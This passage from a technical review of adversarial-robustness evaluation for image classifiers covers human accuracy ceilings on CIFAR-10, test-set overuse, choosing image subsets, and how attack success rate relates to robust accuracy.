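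Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their best network and collected the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures that the network misclassified after the attack. Three members of the research team classified all of the altered pictures, choosing one of the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They then classified the unaltered versions. The language model GPT-4, as a fourth participant, classified the altered pictures.

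On average, the three people classified about 1,675 of the altered pictures correctly, or 64%. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also recognise all 7,371 pictures that the network had classified correctly, which gives an estimated human accuracy of

$$\frac{7371 + 1675}{10000} \approx 90.46\%$$

For GPT-4, which recognised 44.12% of the difficult pictures, the same calculation gives 85.31%.

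They counted an altered picture as valid if at least two of the four participants chose the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. One altered picture of a horse, for example, looked like a dog. The others were too unclear to recognise. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371/9,273), and the estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

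A separate calculation led to a similar ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula for the loss L, a measure of error that here combines performance on clean and attacked pictures:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, so E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. For synthetic data as good as real CIFAR-10 images, they estimated E at 0.48. Accuracy under attack for the networks they trained was close to 1.2575 − 0.7496L, which gives 89.8% at L = 0.48. They estimated that even reaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors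 of the time.

The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but neither is precise. The formula extrapolates from networks that reached at most about 75% to a level no one has observed. The human study had three participants, all from the team that built the network. They also got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions wrong, so perhaps three of the missing 9.5 points come from pictures that are hard to recognise even without an attack. On the other hand, the attack targeted the network and not the participants, so, as Bartoldson and colleagues point out, the human figure does not measure how well people would do if someone attacked them directly.

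With a ceiling near 90%, the leading robust accuracy of 73.71% is about 16 points short of what people achieve, rather than 26 points short of perfection. A score well above 90% at this budget would be suspicious, because the classifier would have to keep the original label on pictures that no longer show the original object. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid pictures from the benchmark, but their list comes from attacks on a single network. Attacks on another network would alter the pictures differently, so someone would have to look at those pictures and make a new list.

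The same thing can happen during training. In one of their examples, the ten-step training attack changed a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the label remained "horse". Adversarial training may therefore teach a network some wrong answers.

### Choosing a training checkpoint on the test set

Researchers have used the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for years to compare methods and select models. During adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images can peak and then fall, which is called robust overfitting. Developers so often save the network at intervals and keep the best checkpoint. If they choose it by its robust accuracy on the test set, the test set becomes part of the training procedure.

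Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured how much choosing a checkpoint on the test set lowers the reported error. They set aside some of the CIFAR-10 training images as a validation set and used it to decide when to stop training a ResNet-18. The resulting network had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is about 20 images in 10,000. It could be larger for developers who also compare many methods and settings, but a validation set avoids the problem with almost no drawback.

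Croce and colleagues warn that researchers had tuned new attacks for so long on the same two or three public networks that some attacks may fit those networks too closely. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the two best attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points. A new attack that gains a few hundredths of a point there may be no better on other defences.

### Fresh test pictures

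Collecting a new test set is a more direct check for overuse. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) did this in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, following the original CIFAR-10 procedure as closely as they could. Their test set, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images. Ordinary classifiers were 4% to 10% less accurate on it than on the original test set.

Recht and colleagues concluded that small differences between the old and new pictures were a more likely cause of this drop than years of tuning on the old ones. Tuning should have hurt the newest models most, because their designers had had the longest to adapt to the test set, but those models had smaller drops. The same four researchers extended the work in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) and found drops of 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on a new ImageNet test set. Each percentage point gained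 on an original test set corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. Progress on the old test sets was therefore real, but the accuracy figures were fragile, as Yadav and Bottou had found for MNIST.

Croce and colleagues repeated the comparison with defended models. They ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.1 and two other variants, one with pictures from a different source and one with artificial corruptions such as blur. Croce and colleagues concluded that robustness carries over, because networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had higher robust accuracy on the variants.

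Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *OODRobustBench*, thought this evidence too narrow. It covered only 39 models with similar architectures, so a linear relationship was unsurprising and might not hold for other models. They tested 706 robust models of many designs on a much larger set of variants and also found an almost perfect linear relationship, but robustness fell considerably. The average falls were 18% for CIFAR-10 models under L∞ attacks, 31% for CIFAR-10 models under L2 attacks and 24% for ImageNet models. These averages cover many kinds of change to the data, so they do not measure how much robustness a model loses on new but similar photographs.

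CIFAR-10 results are therefore more reliable for ranking defences than for estimating their robust accuracy in use. Even the ranking has limits, because these studies changed only the test pictures given to trained models, whereas developers who apply a method to a new problem also train on new data. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* shows that robustness can change drastically even when the network is retrained on the altered pictures and the alteration preserves their meaning.

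### Are attacks at 8/255 too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at 8/255 changes images so heavily that a simple detector can catch nearly all of the altered images, which makes it a poor model of a practical attack.

They tested this with an undefended network and a detector based on the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Adversarial changes often leave a distinctive mark on the strengths of these waves. The detector learned to recognise it from examples of clean and attacked pictures. Lorenz and colleagues then counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped the detector:

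$$\text{ASR under detection} = \text{ASR} \times \text{share of attacked pictures that the detector misses}$$

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a version of the detector that used only the images and no information from inside the network. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest change that will fool a network, whereas AutoAttack and projected gradient descent can use the whole perturbation budget.

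| Attack | Fooled the network | Fooled the network and escaped the detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0% |
| Projected gradient descent | 99.27% | 0% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 42.67% |

The detector also raised false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number, was 96.31% on AutoAttack. If the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, this score implies that the detector flagged about 8% of the clean ones. Rejecting every flagged picture would then reduce clean accuracy by about as much as adversarial training does for the average CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 in Bunzel's matched comparison.

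The main reply is that a detector is itself a defence and must be tested against attackers who know about it. None of the six attacks in the study was designed to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner had bypassed ten earlier detectors with attacks adapted to each. An attacker who knows that the detector checks wave patterns can search for a change that fools the network while keeping those patterns normal. The results in the table do not show whether such a change exists within the perturbation budget.

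AutoAttack is also designed to test whether a network has adversarial examples within the budget, not to keep the changes small or inconspicuous. On an undefended network, a budget of 8/255 is far larger than an attacker needs, which helps explain why attacks that minimise the change were so much harder to detect. An attacker has to make larger changes to fool a robust network, but Lorenz and colleagues did not test one, so their results do not show how well the detector would work alongside adversarial training.

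Second, they argue that results on low-resolution pictures may not apply to larger ones. They shrank ImageNet photographs to several sizes and found that AutoAttack became easier to detect as the size increased. The same type of detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's attacks at 32 by 32 pixels and 4.33% at 64 by 64. It missed about half of DeepFool's attacks at both sizes. These results also depend on attackers who ignore the detector, but researchers still need to test a defence on large photographs to know how it performs on them.

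### The cost of testing on ImageNet

AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor to evaluate a robust CIFAR-10 network on all 10,000 test pictures, or about 4.2 seconds per picture. The 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set would take 59 hours even at that rate, and each typically has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture. Croce and colleagues considered testing on the full set infeasible for a public leaderboard. They drew 5,000 of the pictures at random and published the list, so that every ImageNet entry is tested on the same subset.

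AutoAttack took 1.6 hours to evaluate a ResNet-18, a small network, on 5,000 ImageNet images. The leading ImageNet models take longer, partly because they are much larger. They are also more robust than this ResNet-18, which had a robust accuracy of 25.31%. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once one of its four attacks succeeds, so a more robust model leaves more images on which all four must run to the end.

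Researchers sometimes save time by using a weaker attack rather than a smaller sample. To fit their scaling formula, Bartoldson and colleagues had to evaluate 233 combinations of network and training data, so they used 40 steps of projected gradient descent on the CIFAR-10 test set instead of AutoAttack. They note that this tends to overestimate robust accuracy by about one percentage point. That error is acceptable for following a trend across many networks, but it is as large as some record-holders' lead over their predecessors. For their final results, Bartoldson and colleagues used AutoAttack.

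Evaluators have to resize and crop ImageNet photographs before a network can classify them, and different versions of the same software do this slightly differently. CIFAR-10 largely avoids this problem. Croce and colleagues found that the software version alone could change a model's clean accuracy on the 5,000 ImageNet pictures by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight pictures. They now specify which versions to use.

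## Choosing which inputs to attack

Strong attacks are too slow to run on all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, so most evaluators attack only some of them. They may take the first N images, every k-th image, a random sample or a class-balanced sample, or reuse a published subset. The choice can change a model's measured robustness even if the attack stays the same.

### The first N images and every k-th image

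Taking the first N images is simple, and other researchers can repeat it without a list or a random seed. It is safe only if the order of the images is unrelated to their difficulty.

The order of the test digits matters in MNIST, and the official documentation has it backwards. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, the dataset's web page by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes the first 5,000 test digits as "cleaner and easier than the last 5000". Yadav and Bottou's reconstruction showed the opposite. High-school students wrote the first 5,001 test digits, and 48 census employees wrote the remaining 4,999, which are cleaner. An evaluator who attacks the first 1,000 digits therefore gets only the students' handwriting, and one who trusts the web page and picks the last 5,000 as a harder test gets the easier half.

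Yadav and Bottou report that the clean second half of the test set contributes little to the total test error. Their LeNet-5 network misclassified 82 of the 10,000 test digits. If all 82 were in the first half, the error rate would be 1.64% there and zero in the second half. They did not attack the two halves separately, but digits that a model only just gets right tend to be easier to attack. Testing on the first N digits therefore probably makes a defence look weaker than testing on the full set would.

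A block taken from the clean half also has little variety in handwriting. Each census employee wrote about 104 of the digits, and the digits are in their original order, so 1,000 consecutive digits come from only about ten people.

A more obvious problem is that when images are sorted by class, the first ones cover only a few classes. The ImageNet validation set has 50 photographs for each of its 1,000 classes, and many researchers keep them in one folder per class. If a program reads the folders in order, the first 1,000 photographs come from only 20 classes.

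Taking every k-th image spreads the selection over the whole file, but it can fail if the order has a repeating pattern, as it does in the MNIST training set. Yadav and Bottou found that students wrote all the even-numbered images among the first 58,100, while census employees wrote all the others. A developer who wants 1,000 validation digits might take every 60th training image. Starting from an even number gives about 970 digits by students, and starting from an odd number gives none. An odd step, such as every 59th image, alternates between the two groups.

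### Random and class-balanced draws

A random sample of images is unbiased on average, but any single sample can be somewhat easier or harder than the full set. This variation is usually much larger than the variation from randomness in the attack. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a ResNet-18 with four random seeds and the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and robust accuracy varied by about 0.01 percentage points. Drawing a different random 5,000 photographs would typically change robust accuracy by about 0.6 points.

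A class-balanced draw takes the same number of images from each class. This matters most when there are many classes. A random draw of 1,000 ImageNet photographs misses more than a third of the classes, while a balanced draw includes one from each.

Balancing also removes some of the chance variation, because robustness differs between classes. Croce and colleagues found large differences on CIFAR-10, with deer especially vulnerable to L∞ attacks. But the gain in precision is modest. Suppose a model has a robust accuracy of 45% on half of the classes and 85% on the other half. With 1,000 images, the standard error (the typical distance between one draw's result and the true value) is about 1.5 points for a random draw and 1.4 for a balanced one.

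A test set with equal numbers from each class can mislead if some classes are more common in use. For example, a malware detector may scan a hundred harmless programs for every malicious one, so a balanced test gives malicious programs far more weight than they have in practice. The evaluator may want this, but the overall accuracy then doesn't describe ordinary use. Reporting results for each class separately avoids the problem.

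Equal numbers per class also do not make a sample random. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) built a nearly balanced set of 2,966 ImageNet photographs, aiming for three per class. They first removed photographs that showed no ImageNet object or more than one, which left 39,394. Within each class, they then selected the photographs that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified correctly with the highest confidence, and replaced any that had watermarks, colour filters or similar flaws.

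This suited their aim of finding out whether people notice attacks that alter colours or other content without an L∞ or L2 limit. They wanted clean originals, and they did not want attackers to get credit for photographs that the model already misclassified. Using the same set to measure that ResNet-50's robustness would bias the result in the model's favour, because the set consists of the photographs on which it is most confident.

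### Fixed public subsets

Researchers who use the same published images can compare their results directly. One widely used set comes from a contest at the NeurIPS 2017 conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest, in which teams submitted attacks and defences and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The organisers gave the teams 1,000 images for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final scoring. Researchers who test on "the NeurIPS 2017 images" usually mean the 1,000 development images.

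The organisers collected images that had never appeared in ImageNet or any other public dataset, so that nobody could have tuned a method to them. They labelled the images with a classifier trained on ImageNet and then checked the labels by hand. This may have favoured images that are easy for ordinary classifiers, since an image with a wrong automatic label would have failed the check.

Fazlija and colleagues decided against using this set, although they describe it as the predominant choice in the field. Some of its pictures have watermarks, coloured borders or artificial backgrounds, and all have been resized to standard dimensions. These flaws matter more in studies that ask people whether a picture looks altered than in studies that test only whether a model changes its answer.

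The RobustBench leaderboard uses 5,000 photographs drawn at random from the ImageNet validation set. These are different from the 5,000 secret images used in the 2017 contest, so a paper that mentions "5,000 ImageNet images" should specify which set it used. As with the MNIST test digits, an unusually easy draw would affect the individual scores more than the ranking.

A public subset also loses some of its value as researchers tune their methods on it. One remedy is to keep most of the images hidden. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) proposes collecting 5,000 new images and releasing only 500 of them for development. It divides the other 4,500 into nine batches of 500, eight for intermediate rounds and one for the final. Each round could then use images that no team had seen, though 500 images give a less precise result than 5,000.

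### Ozbulak and colleagues' test of subset choice

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much the choice of images affects an attack's effectiveness. They first grouped earlier ImageNet studies by the number of source images. Most had used only a subset of the validation set, and the most common size appeared to be 1,000 images.

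They studied transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. An attacker with full access to an undefended model nearly always succeeds, so transfer gave more varied results. They used seven undefended networks: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers, ViT-B and the larger ViT-L. They kept only the 19,025 of the 50,000 photographs (38%) that all seven classified correctly.

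The researchers attacked each photograph with projected gradient descent, the Carlini–Wagner attack and MI-FGSM, a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method that carries over part of its direction from earlier steps. Each attack tried to make one network predict a randomly chosen wrong class. At every step, the researchers checked whether the prediction of any of the other six networks had also changed, and they kept the successful example that altered the photograph least. Projected gradient descent and MI-FGSM had an L∞ limit of 38/255, more than nine times the RobustBench limit for ImageNet.

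The attacks produced 825,005 adversarial examples that transferred to at least one other network. Each photograph could transfer between 42 ordered pairs of networks. Averaged over the three attacks, 585 photographs transferred fewer than five times and 1,743 transferred more than 25 times. Photographs that transferred more often tended to need smaller changes.

Ozbulak and colleagues then drew 1,000 of the 19,025 photographs at random, recorded the transfer rate and repeated this 10,000 times. They report that the transfer rate varied by up to 12.5 percentage points between samples, and the average L2 change by up to 1.01. They conclude that even random sampling can lead to conflicting results.

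### How much of the spread is chance?

Nearly all of it. For attacks made on ViT-L and tested on ViT-B, the average transfer rate with projected gradient descent was 67.2%. The standard error for 1,000 photographs is then about 1.45 points. In 10,000 random draws, the highest result should be about 3.85 standard errors above the average and the lowest about as far below it. The expected spread is therefore

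$$2 \times 3.85 \times 1.45 \approx 11.2 \text{ points}$$

The actual results ranged from 61.7% to 74.0%, a spread of 12.3 points. The table gives the same calculation for four pairs of networks, using the unrounded standard error. All results are for projected gradient descent.

| Attack made on → tested on | Average transfer rate | Lowest and highest of 10,000 draws | Actual spread | Spread expected by chance |
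|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L → ViT-B | 67.2% | 61.7%, 74.0% | 12.3 | 11.1 |
| ViT-B → ViT-L | 44.7% | 38.7%, 51.2% | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| ViT-L → AlexNet | 34.2% | 28.1%, 40.4% | 12.3 | 11.2 |
| AlexNet → SqueezeNet | 47.8% | 41.2%, 54.8% | 13.6 | 11.8 |

The last row also shows that the largest spread was somewhat above the 12.5 points that Ozbulak and colleagues give as the maximum.

The extremes of 10,000 draws are a poor guide to an ordinary study, which makes only one. About 95% of single draws would fall within 3 points of the average. Two research groups that each drew 1,000 photographs at random would usually get results within about 4 points of each other. Differences of that size can still reverse the order of two similar attacks, but they come from sample size rather than unusual photographs.

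Selection that is not random can have a much larger effect. Ozbulak and colleagues ranked the photographs by how close a network came to choosing another class. Their measure, Q, divides the probability of the network's second choice by that of its first:

$$Q = \frac{p_{\text{second}}}{p_{\text{first}}}$$

A photograph that a network scores as 50% "cat" and 40% "dog" has a Q of 0.8, while one scored as 98% "cat" and 1% "dog" has a Q of about 0.01. Photographs with a higher Q produced adversarial examples that transferred more often, with a correlation of 0.58 for projected gradient descent. The next table compares the 10% of photographs with the lowest Q to the 10% with the highest.

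| Attack made on → tested on | Transfer rate, lowest tenth by Q | Transfer rate, highest tenth by Q |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L → ViT-B | 52.6% | 86.0% |
| ViT-B → ViT-L | 27.5% | 72.8% |
| ViT-L → AlexNet | 1.7% | 88.2% |
| AlexNet → SqueezeNet | 5.6% | 94.0% |

These gaps range from 33 to 88 points. They are narrower for MI-FGSM, a stronger attack, where the rates from ViT-L to ViT-B were 78.4% and 91.2%. An evaluator can unintentionally cause a smaller version of the same bias, for example by choosing photographs that look like good examples and that the model happens to classify with high confidence.

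Ozbulak and colleagues study transfer between undefended networks and leave defences to future work. The same bias probably affects tests of defended networks, because their robust accuracy is usually well away from both 0% and 100%, so an evaluator can choose from both robust and vulnerable images.

### Should evaluators remove fragile images?

Ozbulak and colleagues call a photograph fragile if its predicted class changes without any attack. They added random noise to each photograph or made it uniformly lighter or darker, within the same limit of 38/255. This changed the prediction of at least one of the seven networks for 9,615 photographs, about half. Adversarial examples made from these transferred far more often than those made from the other 9,410.

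Half is a large share, partly because the test made failures easy to find. The limit was high, the attack made repeated tries with several kinds of change on each photograph, and a photograph counted as fragile if any of seven networks failed on it even once. With a smaller budget or fewer networks, fewer photographs would count as fragile.

Running every attack on every photograph to find the fragile ones takes too much computation for most researchers, so Ozbulak and colleagues suggest using Q instead. They removed equal numbers of photographs with the highest and lowest Q, then repeated the random draws. They report that this reduced the largest spread in transfer rates from 12.5 to 7.6 points. These figures match their results for attacks transferred from ViT-B to ViT-L when they removed a quarter of the photographs at each end of the Q range.

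This reduction is hard to explain. For a given attack and pair of networks, each photograph either transfers or does not, so the spread of random draws depends almost entirely on the average rate and the number of photographs in each draw. The filter lowered the average only from 44.7% to 42.0%, so chance alone should still have produced a spread of about 11 points. A spread of 7.6 points is closer to what chance would produce across about a hundred draws than across 10,000. From ViT-L to ViT-B, the same filter reduced the spread only from 12.3 to 10.1 points. The filter therefore does not dependably make random samples more consistent, whereas attacking more photographs does.

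The argument for removing fragile photographs is stronger when the aim is to compare attacks. If random noise changes the model's answer on a photograph, a successful attack on that photograph shows little about how good the attack is. Photographs on which no attack can change the answer are equally uninformative. Leaving out both kinds focuses the comparison on the photographs where the attacks differ.

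Removing fragile images when evaluating a defence hides failures. If random noise within the budget can fool a model on an image, the model is not robust on that image, and an attacker needs no skill to exploit this weakness. Ozbulak and colleagues themselves expect that attackers could use fragile images to get past defences.

The researchers' own results show how much filtering can lower the measured success rate. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, 12.5% of examples made on ViT-L transferred to AlexNet. After the researchers removed the quarter of photographs with the highest Q and the quarter with the lowest, the rate fell to 4.0%, although AlexNet was no more robust than before. The quarter with the highest Q had a transfer rate of 41.5%, so it accounted for about five sixths of all the successes.

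A filter based on Q also depends on the model. It would remove different photographs for two defences with different confidence scores, so the evaluator would no longer be comparing them on the same test. Croce and colleagues found that most networks trained to resist L∞ attacks are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their stated probabilities suggest. A fixed cut-off for Q would tend to remove more photographs for such a network than for an equally accurate but more confident one.

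Evaluators of a defence should therefore keep the fragile images in the main result. They can also report results for the fragile and remaining images separately, as long as they use the same split for every model.

### What to publish

The most useful record is a list of the images. File names or other permanent identifiers are safer than positions in the dataset, because two copies may be ordered differently. Croce and colleagues published such a list for RobustBench, and Ozbulak and colleagues released their list of fragile photographs and the results for every photograph they attacked.

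Evaluators should also publish the random seed, the sampling code and the selection rule. The seed alone may not reproduce the sample if the software or the order of the files has changed. In the rule, they should state which images were eligible, whether the sample was balanced by class, and which images they removed or replaced and why.

Evaluators should draw the test images only once, before running any attack. Otherwise they could try several seeds and report the most favourable result. With 1,000 images and a standard error of 1.45 points, the best of ten random draws is on average about 2.2 points better than a typical one. Readers cannot tell from a published seed that nine other draws were discarded, so a subset that someone else fixed in advance gives stronger protection.

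A complete description can be short: "We drew 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at random, without replacement, using seed 0, before running any attack. We excluded no images. The list and the code are in the repository."

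## Filtering to inputs the model already classifies correctly

A classifier may label a photograph of a cat as "dog" before anyone has altered it. If the label is still "dog" after an attack, the attacker did not cause the error. Many researchers therefore use correct-only filtering, which leaves out inputs the model already misclassifies. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks on models that combine sound, vision and text, filters this way so that the models' ordinary errors do not inflate the attack success rate (ASR). Carlini and colleagues note, however, that papers differ on whether an adversarial example has to start from a correctly classified input.

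If a model has a clean accuracy of 60% and an attack returns every image unchanged, the ASR is 0% with the filter and 40% without it.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested 16 image classifiers against 15 attacks and used a different denominator for different measures. Accuracy under attack is the robust accuracy defined earlier, a share of all N test inputs. The ASR of an untargeted attack is a share of the M inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack:

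$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(a(x_i)) \ne y_i\big]$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For a targeted attack with the chosen class tᵢ, they divide by all N inputs again:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{targeted}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = t_i\big]$$

Errors on clean inputs matter less for targeted attacks, because such an error counts as a success only if the model predicts the target class. Dong and colleagues chose each target at random from the wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, which has nine wrong classes for every image, a model with a clean error of 10% would then classify only about 1.1% of images as their target class without any attack.

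### Converting ASR to robust accuracy

Suppose a model classifies M of N inputs correctly and an untargeted attack breaks S of these. Clean accuracy C is M/N, ASR is S/M, and M − S inputs are still correct. Robust accuracy R is therefore

$$R = \frac{M-S}{N} = \frac{M}{N}\left(1-\frac{S}{M}\right) = C\,(1-\mathrm{ASR})$$

For example, a clean accuracy of 90% and an ASR of 40% give a robust accuracy of 54%. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. It is exact in their study because they attack only correctly classified inputs and count all others as wrong.

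The formula robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR) fails if the attack success rate (ASR) is computed over all inputs. This unfiltered ASR includes inputs the model already misclassified and equals 1 − robust accuracy, so multiplying by clean accuracy counts those errors twice. For a model with a clean accuracy of 89.02% and a robust accuracy of 57.67%, the unfiltered ASR is 42.33%, and the formula would give a robust accuracy of 51.3%, more than six points too low.

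The formula also fails for targeted attacks. If the attacker wants "lorry" and the model changes its answer from "cat" to "dog", the attack has missed its target, but the answer is still wrong. The formula would count this image as correctly classified and overestimate robust accuracy.

Finally, the ASR and the clean accuracy have to be measured on the same kind of inputs. Some evaluators attack only a random sample of, say, 1,000 images that the model classifies correctly. Multiplying 1 − ASR by the clean accuracy on the full test set then gives a fair estimate of robust accuracy. The estimate is too high if the evaluators instead chose images that are unusually easy to classify.

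### Attacks that correct the model's mistakes

Dong and colleagues calculate accuracy from the model's answers on all N altered inputs, including those it misclassified at the start. An attack can accidentally turn some of these into correct answers. If this happens to W inputs, the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{M-S+W}{N} = C\,(1-\mathrm{ASR}) + \frac{W}{N}$$

The extra W/N is not robustness, because a real attacker would leave those inputs alone and keep the error.

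Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found this problem in the published evaluation of a defence by Sen and colleagues. The attack code worked, but the evaluation gave it the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it tried to move each image away from the predicted class. The two labels are the same when the model classifies an image correctly. But if the model had labelled a cat as "dog", the attack pushed the image away from "dog", and sometimes the new prediction was "cat". When Zimmermann and colleagues switched to the true labels, the defence's robust accuracy fell drastically. Their test for weak attacks had missed the bug because it uses a modified classifier that makes no errors on unaltered inputs.

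Such corrections can raise robust accuracy by at most the model's clean error, so they matter most for defences with low clean accuracy. Attacking only the inputs that the model already classifies correctly prevents the problem if the evaluators count every skipped input as wrong when they calculate robust accuracy.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much corrections matter for attacks that are not aimed at a particular model, such as noise and coloured geometric masks. For some of their test sets they had only the altered pictures, so they could not tell which ones a model had classified correctly before. They estimated ASR from the model's accuracy on similar clean pictures and its accuracy on the altered ones:

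$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{approx}} = \frac{C - \mathrm{Acc}}{C}$$

They checked this estimate on 36 models and 19 attacks for which they had both versions of the pictures. It was too low by 3.09 percentage points on average, because it ignores pictures that change from wrong to right. This shortfall is W/M in the notation above. For a model with a clean accuracy of 80%, a shortfall of 3.09 points means the attack corrected the model's classification of about 2.5% of all pictures, or one in eight of those the model had misclassified. The estimate still ranked the models consistently.

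Counting corrected mistakes as successes can also make an attack look better than it is. *Almost for Free* (2026), which attacks ImageNet classifiers with simple image filters, defines ASR as the share of images whose predicted class changes, so changing a wrong answer to the right one counts as a success. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this the "prediction change" definition, and distinguish it from the "corrupted instance" definition, which compares the new answer with the true label of the source input. The two definitions agree on every input that the model originally classified correctly, so they give the same ASR when the test set contains only those inputs.

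### How ASR and robust accuracy can rank defences differently

ASR and robust accuracy always rank two attacks on the same model in the same order, because the model's clean accuracy is the same for both. But they can rank the robustness of two models differently. The table shows four networks from the 2021 RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, which Croce and colleagues ranked by robust accuracy at 8/255. The last column is calculated with the conversion formula.

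| Place in 2021 | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-70-16, extra data | 92.23% | 66.56% | 27.8% |
| 16 | PreActResNet-18, extra data | 89.02% | 57.67% | 35.2% |
| 17 | WideResNet-70-16, no extra data | 85.29% | 57.14% | 33.0% |
| 56 | Five-layer network | 44.73% | 32.64% | 27.0% |

The network in 16th place has a higher robust accuracy than the one in 17th, but attacks on it also succeed more often. On the 10,000 test images, it starts with 373 more correct answers and loses 320 more of them to the attack, so it finishes 53 ahead. In general, the model with the higher robust accuracy also has the higher ASR whenever its relative lead in clean accuracy is larger than its relative lead in robust accuracy:

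$$1 < \frac{R_1}{R_2} < \frac{C_1}{C_2}$$

For these two networks, the ratios are 1.009 for robust accuracy and 1.044 for clean accuracy.

The small five-layer network trained for certification is a more extreme case. If Croce and colleagues had ranked the models by ASR, it would have risen from 56th place to joint first, equal to one decimal place with a network that has almost twice its robust accuracy. The small network classifies few images correctly, and these are probably the easy ones, which are harder to attack. A classifier that labels every image "cat" would have an even lower ASR, 0%, because no attack can change its output, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be only 10%.

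Robust accuracy measures how often a model is right under attack. Someone choosing between models that will face attacks usually needs this figure and clean accuracy. ASR measures only how likely an attacker is to make the model wrong on an input it would otherwise get right. It is more useful for studying the attack, or for measuring how much of a model's ordinary performance survives. The difference C − R is the accuracy lost to the attack as a share of all inputs, which is 31.35 percentage points for the 16th network and 28.15 for the 17th.

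The L1 distance is the sum of the changes to all the values in an image, so an attacker can spend the whole budget on a few large changes. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limited the size of each change and measured how much of the attack's success remained. They divided the ASR with the limit by the ASR without it, for the same model and the same correctly classified images. ASR is well suited to this comparison because the number of images cancels out, so the model's clean accuracy does not affect the ratio. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, limits of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate.

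### A filter for each model, a common filter or no filter

Evaluators who compare several models can filter the inputs separately for each model, keep only the inputs that all the models classify correctly, or not filter at all. Suppose they test models A and B on ten images and get the following results.

| Images | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | right before and after the attack | right before and after the attack |
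| 4 | right before and after the attack | right, then wrong |
| 5 | right, then wrong | right, then wrong |
| 6–8 | right, then wrong | wrong before and after the attack |
| 9–10 | wrong before and after the attack | wrong before and after the attack |

Model A has a clean accuracy of 80% and a robust accuracy of 40%. Model B has 50% and 30%. Their success rates depend on the filter:

| Filter | ASR on model A | ASR on model B |
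|---|---|---|
| Separate filter for each model | 4/8 = 50% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Common filter (images 1–5) | 1/5 = 20% | 2/5 = 40% |
| No filter | 6/10 = 60% | 7/10 = 70% |

Filtering separately for each model makes model B seem more robust, although it is right less often both with and without the attack. Images 6 to 8 count against model A, which classifies them correctly only without the attack, but not against model B, which misclassifies them even without it. Each model in effect has its own test set, and a weak model's test set tends to be easier.

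*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) filters the test images separately for each detector. It counts only the fakes that the detector caught before the attack, and measures how many of them pass as authentic afterwards. According to the paper, this separates the effect of the attack from existing errors and makes detectors with different clean performance easier to compare. It does remove existing errors from the numerator, but the detectors are still tested on different sets of fakes. A detector that catches only crude fakes could have a low attack success rate because crude fakes are hard to disguise. The share of all fakes that get through is at least as important, because a fake that gets through without any attack is also a failure for someone who relies on the detector.

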